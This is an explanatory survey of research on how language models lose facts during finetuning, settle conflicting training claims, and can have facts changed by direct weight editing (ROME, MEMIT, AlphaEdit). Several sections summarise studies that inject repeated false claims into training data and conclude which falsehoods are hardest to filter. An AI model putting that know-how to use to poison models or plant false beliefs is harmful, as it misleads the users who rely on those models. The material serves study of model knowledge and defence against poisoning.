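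Kaplan and colleagues explain it with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has an internal vector, or key, that retrieves its answer. Learning that subject $j$ has answer $a_j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an older subject $h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the keys of the two subjects, $u_y$ and $u_{a_j}$ are the vectors for the answers, and $\bar u_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets measure how much two vectors point in the same direction. If the keys don't overlap, the last factor is zero and learning the new fact doesn't affect the old one. Because "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar keys, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan.

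This is strong evidence that interference causes much of the damage, but the experiment covered only places and their countries. It is less clear that similar names can explain the errors Gekhman and colleagues found on quite different types of question.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that finetuning a small model on facts about new people damaged its recall of facts about the old ones. Most of the loss came in the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network with no attention showed the same behaviour, so the researchers attribute the loss mainly to changes in the feed-forward layers. Mixing data about the old people back into the training set only partly prevented the loss.

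How unknown facts are distributed in a dataset may matter more than their overall share of it. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, finetuned models on questions about four attributes of invented people, such as their university. When every example of one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it already knew. Even a small number of new facts caused severe damage if the data contained no known examples of the same attribute, but including known examples made the damage much smaller.

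Dang and colleagues found that a model trained on new facts attended less to the person's name in a question. This seems to conflict with the stable attention patterns in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, though the models and training differed. Adding a few known facts near the end of finetuning restored attention to the name and repaired much of the damage.

Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to prevent the damage. If the finetuning is only meant to teach a task, developers can train the attention layers and freeze the rest. A model trained this way learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on known ones. Training only the feed-forward layers taught the model 94% of the unknown facts but lowered accuracy on known ones to 78%.

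If the model also needs to learn the new facts, developers can save a copy of it after one pass over known facts, then penalize the model for later changes that move its output probabilities away from the copy's. This method, self-distillation, reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary finetuning. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves worked much less well.

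## How models settle conflicting claims in their training data

Training data contain contradictions. One page may date a company's founding to 1996 and another to 1998, or a rumour may stay online alongside its correction. A model trained on both versions has to divide its probability between them, and it could do so in at least three ways. It could favour the version that appears most often, the one in text that looks reliable, or the one that agrees with other claims in the data.

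### Frequency

The training objective itself favours frequency. Suppose a share $q$ of the statements about a fact give one answer and the rest give another, and nothing in the surrounding text shows which is coming. If the model gives the first answer probability $p$, its average prediction error is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. If 70% of the statements give the first answer, the ideal model gives it a probability of 0.7. A model that always outputs its most probable answer will then give it every time, so a modest majority in the data can become a unanimous answer.

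Models finetuned on two versions of a fact tend to keep both. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), four models finetuned on conflicting facts gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL. For facts without a conflict, the models gave the answer a probability of 0.60 to 0.66.

Repetition is less likely to make a model adopt a false claim when the claim contradicts something the model already knows. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further pretrained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, on text about 52 well-known facts. They paired each fact with a plausible false answer, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for the object hockey players hit. The texts imitated encyclopedia articles, news, forum posts, social media and academic prose, and false texts made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the total.

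At a dose of 10%, the models gave the false answer 21% to 28% of the time. At 50%, most of them gave it more than 60% of the time, and at 90% and 100% they gave it 79% to 91% of the time. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The 3-billion-weight model was the most resistant, while the largest gave the most false answers at the highest doses. The share of ambiguous answers fell as the dose rose, from 35% to 15% in the 3-billion-weight model, so the models were adopting the false answer and not just becoming less clear in their answers.

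Churina and colleagues also compared the scores of the true and false answers after each layer, to see where the change happened. When asked for the striped animal related to the horse, an early checkpoint and the same model after 11,610 steps both scored "zebra" higher than "okapi" in the early layers. From layer 9 onwards, the later version scored "okapi" higher. When asked for the fastest animal, the later version scored "cheetah" much higher in the early layers, but this lead shrank in the middle layers and fell sharply from about layer 26. These are only two examples, and the researchers didn't test whether these layers cause the false answers by altering them.

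The doses were large in absolute terms. At four texts per step, a run of 11,610 steps includes about 890 texts per fact, so a 10% dose would mean roughly 90 false texts about each fact. The results at that dose are the least certain. There was no run without false texts, so some of the false answers may have been the models' own mistakes. Some of the scoring is also doubtful. One answer listed as flipped calls the hockey object "a small, hard disc made of vulcanized rubber", which describes a puck. These problems are much less likely to explain the high rates at the larger doses.

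Familiar facts, such as which animal runs fastest, changed most easily, while more specialized ones, such as the year of a global influenza epidemic, held up better. If the total number of exposures since the start of pretraining decided the outcome, familiar facts would be harder to change than specialized ones. The fading of old exposures can explain why a few hundred recent texts outweigh pretraining, but not why the best-known facts are the easiest to change.

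### The comparison with illusory truth

Churina and colleagues liken their results to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a claim as truer if they have met it before. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, describe the first demonstration in 1977. College students rated 60 statements in three sessions two weeks apart, and gave higher truth ratings to repeated statements, whether true or false. Later studies found the effect even for claims that contradict what people know. According to *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), the effect grows with more exposures and weakens with a longer delay before the rating.

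The analogy between people and models describes their behaviour fairly well. Both are more likely to accept a false claim when it is repeated, although repetition adds no evidence, and prior knowledge only partly protects them. In both, the effect grows with the number of exposures and fades with time.

The analogy is much weaker as an explanation. Psychologists usually attribute the human effect to fluency: a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Training can produce a similar effect without this step because each gradient update directly raises the probability of the words in the text. A model would therefore learn to repeat a false sentence even if it had no way of judging truth. The amount of repetition needed also differs, since a single earlier exposure is enough to raise people's ratings of a statement's truth.

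Studies of people ask them to rate how true a statement is, while Churina and colleagues mostly tested which answer a model produces. When they asked a trained model whether it was true or false that hockey players hit a ball, it described a quiz about hockey instead of judging the claim.

Bouleimen and colleagues followed the human procedure more closely, but they put the repetition in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. They had four models act as social media users and read five short feeds. Each feed contained the same statement among others that appeared only once. The models then rated that statement and three new ones for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. If repetition raised all four ratings alike, the effect would be a general response to familiarity.

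Repeating statements in the prompt affected the four models differently. In Gemma 3 4B, repetition changed only truth ratings, while Qwen2.5 7B rated repeated statements higher on every scale. Llama 3.1 8B rated them slightly truer but lower on other scales, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change. Language models therefore don't consistently share the human tendency to rate repeated statements as truer, at least when the repetition is in the prompt.

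### Source

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a claim's source, and not just its frequency, affects what a model learns, by finetuning GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions without a source, which matched one outlet or the other. The researchers varied how often these matched TechNews, then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two conflicting reports.

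| How often TechNews was right | How often the model gave the TechNews version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had learned which outlet to follow from how accurate each had been about other chatbots. It followed TechNews more often than TechNews was right, as expected if it always gives the more probable of two answers. The 60% in the last row is an average over five training runs that varied a good deal, so it may be partly chance. The test measured only whether the model could recall descriptions. When Berglund and colleagues also required it to behave as the more reliable outlet described, their early results were inconclusive.

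A model can apply what it has learned about a source to later training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They finetuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about the aliases, along with separate statements about who each alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which marked whether it agreed with the answers or contradicted them.

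In a second round, the model trained only on sentences about new aliases, with nothing to show which were right. It learned to predict sentences with and without the reliable string equally well, but it relied more on those with the string when answering questions. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a partial explanation in the gradients. After the first round, the gradient for a sentence with the reliable string was closer in direction to the gradients for the matching questions, so a training step on such a sentence also improved the answers. The effect weakened as batches grew and nearly disappeared when each batch held almost all the data. But the model also did worse at everything with batches that large, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

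When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on sentences that began with a string it had never seen before. The researchers can't explain this. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable string rather than to trust the reliable one.

Ordinary text doesn't come with such labels, but its style may serve the same purpose. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) finetuned LLaMA 2 7B on two conflicting sets of facts about each of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five biographies in one style gave one set, and five in another style gave the other. They then counted how often the model gave a higher probability to a short statement of a fact from one set than to the same statement with the conflicting fact from the other.

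The newspaper version won 63.9% of comparisons with novels and 60.7% of those with social media, where 50% would mean no preference. Correctly spelled text won 59.5% of comparisons with misspelled text. Newspapers and scientific reports were about equal. The newspaper version still beat the novel version when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the test.

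Li and colleagues propose that models develop these preferences because claims in some styles agree more often with the rest of the pretraining data, so the model learns to give more weight to text in those styles. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added neutral texts that supported one group or the other. With equal support, the model had no preference. The more the neutral texts favoured one group, the more the model favoured that group's claims about people the neutral texts didn't cover. The model learned this even when the only way to tell the groups apart was whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

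The same method changed the preferences from pretraining. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the newspaper and novel versions had equal support, and it reversed when the novel version had nine supporting texts for every one supporting the newspaper version. Agreement with other text can therefore create or remove a preference during finetuning. It is less certain that such agreement created the original preferences, because Li and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data. The model also learned facts in newspaper style faster when there was no conflict, so some of the preference may come from how easy the text is to learn.

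Models may believe a source's claims even when warned that the source is unreliable. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on other finetuning experiments, describes models that accepted claims even when the documents attributed them to a debunked conspiracy website. In the experiments with invented outlets and newspapers, other training text contradicted the less reliable source. Models may need such contradictions before they discount a source.

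### Fit with other claims

A model could also judge a claim by the other claims around it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which says that true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a page that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to say next that the Earth is flat. A model that keeps track of whether a text has been true so far can therefore predict the rest of it better.

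Their evidence that errors cluster in real text is limited. In 2,913 news articles, about 2.1% of the events with a definite label were labelled false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as they would be if false events were spread at random. But "false" here means that the article presents the event as not having happened, so the result shows clustering of denials rather than errors.

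The benefit to prediction is easier to establish. Suppose each training text names a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and a second attribute $y'$, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$. A model that has memorized the facts can check the first pair and find out which kind of text it is in. If there are very many possible attributes, this lowers the average error on the second attribute by

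$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is one bit when half of the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, so the incentive is weak if falsehoods are rare.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a minimal transformer, with one attention layer, a normalization step and no feed-forward layers, would learn this strategy. The training data covered 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the texts were true. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that stage, it confidently predicted the memorized attribute for the second subject even when the first pair was false. A linear probe could distinguish true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident after a false first pair.

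A simplified version of the model shows how this can work. When the model reaches the second subject, attention to the first pair adds a vector proportional to

$$-\alpha_1 e_x+\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)}+\beta_1 u_{g(x)}-\beta_2 u_y$$

where $g(x)$ is the correct attribute of $x$ and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs. The vectors $e$ stand for input tokens, the vectors $u$ for possible predictions, and the coefficients are positive. If the pair is true, $g^{-1}(y)$ is $x$ and $g(x)$ is $y$, so the first two terms partly or fully cancel, and so do the last two. If it is false, all four terms remain and the vector is longer. Normalization then scales the total to a fixed length. After a true pair, less of that length goes to leftovers from the first pair, so the prediction for the second subject comes out stronger.

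Small transformers with feed-forward layers also memorized first and separated true from false later when trained on pairs of real facts and falsified versions. In Llama 3 8B, which had ordinary pretraining, the correct answer in a factual statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. This agrees with the hypothesis but doesn't show that the large model uses the same mechanism.

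The hypothesis also doesn't imply that a model can tell what is true independently of how often a claim appears. In these experiments, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in training. If most texts repeated a false claim, it would count as true, and a correction would count as an error.

### When the rules compete

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, set fit against frequency by training small transformers on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability. If the model gives the correct solution a probability of $c$ and the possible wrong ones probabilities of $w_1$ to $w_n$, that share is

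$$\frac{c}{c+w_1+\dots+w_n}$$

The wrong solutions include every one that the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%.

When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, it was 48.8%, and the small shortfall came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Models with up to 3 billion weights gave similar results in a related experiment. A consistent false rule is as learnable as the true one, so fit gives the truth no advantage over it. (One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, did lose to the truth, and Krestnikov can't say why.)

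When the errors were consistent, the model usually preferred the more frequent solution. It chose the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors needed a larger majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had 36% of the probability, rather than the 20% expected from frequency alone. The other 64% was spread over at least four wrong solutions, which therefore averaged at most 16% each, so scattered errors can outnumber the correct solution without any one of them replacing it.

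A model can also give more weight to a claim's source than to how well the claim fits the rest of its training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in which sentences with the reliable string were true for 95% of aliases and sentences with the unreliable string were false for 95%. The model made more use of the few false sentences with the reliable string than of the few true sentences with the unreliable one, even though its training questions contradicted the false sentences.

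None of these training experiments directly tested a common claim from a poor source against a rare claim from a good one, which is the usual situation with a popular rumour. The closest evidence comes from claims in the prompt, which don't change the model's weights. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and products. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when a table from one social media user appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's version.

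The repeated text changed the models' preference. When two users' names appeared above a single copy of the table, the models still favored the government. Instructing them to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their original preference. Repetition may work differently in training, where a model learns less from exact copies of a sentence than from restatements.

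When competing versions of a claim are each consistent and nothing marks one as more reliable, a model comes closest to believing the version that appears most often in its training data. If the versions are equally common, the model can favor one based on its source or style, provided it has learned from other training data which kinds of text to rely on. True claims benefit from agreeing with one another mainly when the false claims don't. How plausible a claim already seems to the model also affects whether the model adopts it. The hardest falsehood to filter out in training is therefore a plausible one that many documents repeat consistently in the style of a reliable source.

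## How direct weight editing works

A model that has learned a false claim, or a fact that has since changed, is hard to correct with ordinary training. The model may need to see the corrected fact hundreds of times, and training on it can damage the model's recall of other facts. Direct weight editing is meant to avoid both problems. Researchers calculate what change to a few weight matrices would make the model give the new answer, then add that change to the weights. This can take a few seconds per fact, and afterwards the model can use the new fact without seeing it in the prompt.

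The main alternative to weight editing is to look up the new fact when a question needs it and put it in the prompt. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a simple version of this did better than every weight-editing method they tested, and that the edits damaged the models' other abilities. But researchers also use weight editing to test ideas about how models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing), for that purpose, not for large-scale updating.

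### Finding a place to edit

ROME changes one feed-forward layer. To decide which layers matter, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal: the model continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers put back one hidden state $h$ from the first run. The effect of that state is

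$$\text{IE} = P_{*,h}(o) - P_{*}(o)$$

where $P_{*}(o)$ is the probability of the correct answer $o$ with noise and $P_{*,h}(o)$ is its probability with noise and $h$ restored. A large effect means that $h$ carried information the model needed.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the original value of one state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. The researchers also restored the feed-forward and attention outputs separately to find out which produced this information. They restored ten neighbouring layers at a time because single layers had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention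 outputs only 1.6.

These are averages, and some facts behave differently. For "Windows Media Player", the first word mattered most for recalling the manufacturer. But the overall pattern pointed to middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, so ROME edits there. When Meng and colleagues tried other layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL, edits at around the 18th layer carried over best to reworded prompts.

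### A key, a value and an update

A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices, and ROME changes only the second, $W$. Geva and colleagues treated each row of the first matrix as a separate key. ROME instead treats all the activations between the two matrices as a single key $k$, which $W$ turns into a value $Wk$. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that makes the model answer "Paris".

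The key is an average over several texts that end with the subject:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $x_j$ is one of $N$ short random texts placed before it, and $k(\cdot)$ gives the activations at the subject's last token in the chosen layer. Meng and colleagues had the model generate 50 such texts, each two to ten tokens long. Averaging over them reduces the influence of any one text.

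ROME finds the value by gradient descent with the weights frozen. It looks for the vector $z$ that would make the model give the new answer if the layer produced $z$ at the subject's last token. The quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}(o_* \mid x_j + p) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{z}(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $P$ is the unmodified model's probability, $P_z$ is the probability with the layer's output replaced by $z$, $p$ is the prompt and $o_*$ is the new answer. The first term is small when "Paris" is probable. The second measures how much the replacement changes the model's continuations of $p'$, which is "The Space Needle is a". This encourages the model to keep treating the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The best $z$ becomes the new value $v_*$.

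The last step is to change $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ while disturbing other keys as little as possible. Suppose the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ are their values. ROME assumes that pretraining has made $W$ the best least-squares map from $K$ to $V$, which means that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should minimize the same squared error but also satisfy $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ gives

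$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C = KK^{\top}$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, so

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. The formula needs only $C$, which is the uncentred covariance of the model's keys up to a constant factor. Nobody can list all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text.

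The formula also gives the side effects of an edit. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(\hat{W} - W)k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key with no overlap with it, measured through $C^{-1}$. This closely resembles the interference that Kaplan and colleagues proposed to explain why finetuning on "Bergadena" changed answers about Milan.

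The calculation can fail badly in special cases, such as when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". The update's size and the formula's denominator were both about a thousand times outside their usual range, and the edited model became far worse at predicting ordinary text.

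### A small example

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the update works. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the layer initially returns every key unchanged. The edit should map the key $(1, 0)$ to the value $(0, 1)$. The difference between the new value and the current output is $(-1, 1)$ and the denominator is 1, so

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

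The edited layer maps $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, as intended. It still maps $(0, 1)$ to itself, because this key is at right angles to the edited one. But the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ overlaps with the edited key, so its output changes from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. If that key belonged to another landmark in Seattle, the edit would have changed what the model retrieves about that landmark.

The size of an update is usually its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here the norm is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

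### Many facts over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. Instead of requiring each new key to produce exactly its new value, MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new facts together:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \hat{W}k_i - m_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\lVert \hat{W}k_i - m_i\rVert^2$$

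The first sum covers $n$ old facts and the second covers $u$ new ones, with keys $k_i$ and values $m_i$. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives: ROME imposes the new fact as an exact constraint, and MEMIT treats it as one more error to reduce. The best update is

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and $R = M_1 - WK_1$ is the gap between the new values $M_1$ and what the layer currently produces for those keys. The matrix $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets how strongly the edit protects old facts. A typical value of $\lambda$ is 15,000.

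In the small example, setting $C_0$ to the identity makes MEMIT's update half the size of ROME's. The edited key produces $(0.5, 0.5)$ instead of $(0, 1)$, and $(0.8, 0.6)$ moves only to $(0.4, 1)$.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find a hidden state $z_i$ at the last of these layers that would produce the new answer. It then works upwards through the layers. At layer $l$, the update aims to add

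$$\frac{z_i - h_i^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

to the output, where $L$ is the last layer in the range and $h_i^L$ is the current hidden state there. With six layers, the first covers a sixth of the gap, the second a fifth of what remains, and the last all of the rest. Changing one layer alters the input to the next, so MEMIT recalculates the states after every step.

Making 10,000 edits to GPT-J took 7.4 hours with MEMIT, or about three seconds per fact, and 12.3 hours with ROME, or about four. Finetuning on the same facts took only 29 minutes, but the finetuned model could no longer generate normal text. When there are many facts to change, that damage is a better argument for direct editing than speed.

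### Protecting existing facts

MEMIT balances preserving old facts against adding new ones, so a large enough batch of edits can still change what the model retrieves for the old facts. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this trade-off by allowing only updates that leave the outputs for a chosen set of old keys unchanged.

They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and look for directions that these keys don't use. To find them, they calculate the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which are directions along which this matrix only stretches or shrinks a vector. If the stretching factor, or eigenvalue, is zero, none of the keys has any component in that direction. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat{U}$, the projection is

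$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$$

Multiplying any update $\Delta$ by $P$ removes the part that would affect the protected keys. Since $\Delta PK_0 = 0$,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the layer gives the same outputs for those keys as before. AlphaEdit then minimizes

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta PK_p\rVert^2$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the update small, and the third protects the earlier edits. The solution is

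$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{\top}P(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

where $R = V_1 - WK_1$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The projection depends only on the protected keys, so researchers can calculate it once and reuse it.

Suppose the small example has to protect $(0.8, 0.6)$. The only direction at right angles to this key is $(0.6, -0.8)$, so

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0.36&-0.48\\-0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

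The edited key $(1, 0)$ keeps only the part $(0.36, -0.48)$, which has length 0.6. To map it exactly to $(0, 1)$, the update has to make up for the missing length:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\frac{\begin{pmatrix}0.36&-0.48\end{pmatrix}}{0.36} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&1.33\\1&-1.33\end{pmatrix}$$

The update with protection has a norm of about 2.36, compared with 1.41 without it. The closer the edited key is to a protected one, the larger an exact update has to be. The larger update can also change the outputs for unprotected keys. For example, $(0, 1)$, which the simple edit did not affect, now produces $(1.33, -0.33)$.

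AlphaEdit limits the size of such updates, but the edit may then be incomplete. In this example, its formula moves the output only 26% of the way to the new value. With a key ten times as long, it would move the output 97% of the way, so the limit matters less when keys are long.

| Update | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Output for (0.8, 0.6) | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
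| ROME | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | 1.41 |
| MEMIT, one layer | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 1) | 0.71 |
| Exact edit with (0.8, 0.6) protected | (0, 1) | (1.33, −0.33) | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.36 |
| AlphaEdit | (0.74, 0.26) | (0.35, 0.65) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.62 |

Protecting both $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$ would leave no direction for an edit. Real layers have a similar problem, because 100,000 keys far outnumber the dimensions of a key and eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues therefore count any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate. The protection covers a fact outside the sample only if its key is made up of the same directions as the sampled keys.

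### Scores and early results

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores. Efficacy measures whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, and the paraphrase score does the same for reworded prompts. Specificity measures whether the model keeps the answers that the edit should not change. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, the model should still say that other Seattle buildings are in Seattle.

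The exact definitions depend on the benchmark. Meng and colleagues created CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, for their work on ROME. An edit counts as successful there if the new answer is more probable than the original one:

$$P(o_*) > P(o_c)$$

where $o_c$ is the original answer. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the inequality goes the other way. A second benchmark, zsRE, consists of ordinary questions and requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction.

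The table shows the results on CounterFact that made each method well known, as percentages.

| Method and model | Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | Specificity before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | One at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 89.5 |

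When ROME appeared, other methods did well on one score but poorly on another. Finetuning one layer of GPT-2 XL gave 100% efficacy but 40.4% specificity. Limiting how much the weights could change raised specificity to 70.3% but lowered the paraphrase score from 87.9% to 48.7%. In the comparison on Llama 3, MEMIT's efficacy was 65.7%, so adding the projection seemed a large improvement.

But CounterFact's three scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, and both can be very low. A model that preferred one or the other at random would score about 50% on all three. After 10,000 ROME edits in sequence, GPT-J scored 50.2%, 50.4% and 50.2%, and the text it generated about the edited subjects had almost nothing in common with reference texts for the new facts. An efficacy of 50% can therefore mean that the model is broken, not that half the edits worked.

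### How scoring inflates success

Many evaluations also give the model part of the answer. Under teacher forcing, the test supplies the correct tokens up to each position and checks whether the model predicts the next one. If the new answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the model is given "Massachusetts" even if it would have started with something else. The remaining words are then easy to predict even without the question.

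In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can guess in this way. They asked an unedited Llama 3 8B model 2,000 of the questions that zsRE uses to measure specificity. Its answers matched the reference answers on only about 33%. On the other questions, it still predicted 37.6% of the reference tokens correctly under teacher forcing. A specificity score on such questions is therefore weak evidence of whether an edit has preserved the model's knowledge. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit instead.

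In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the usual scoring of efficacy with a more realistic test. They edited models to correct wrong answers, one question at a time. With the usual scoring, average success was about 96%. When Llama 2 7B had to generate its own answers, success averaged 38.5% across six methods.

This average includes GRACE and WISE, which add new modules to the model and scored only 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME and MEMIT scored 58.5% and 55.2%. The realistic test also made four changes: it added task instructions to the prompt, let the model generate freely, let it stop on its own, and used another language model to judge the answers. Yang and colleagues used 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B to separate the effects of these changes. The table shows ROME's success rate, with each row adding one change to the row above.

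| Scoring | Question alone | With task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier tokens supplied | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| Model generates its own tokens | 96.7% | 85.1% |
| A language model judges the answer | 95.4% | 78.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 47.8% | 55.6% |

Supplying the earlier tokens raised ROME's score by about 2 points when the prompt contained only the question, and by 8 points when it also included instructions. This made a bigger difference for some other methods, such as WISE, which fell from 83.8% to 59.2% with instructions.

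Cutting off the answer at the length of the correct one had a much larger effect, and teacher forcing does this automatically. When the edited models could continue, they often repeated the answer repeatedly or added something false. One model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name. In such cases the edit inserted the new fact, but the full response was still poor. Some of this may have little to do with editing, since task instructions alone helped the model stop.

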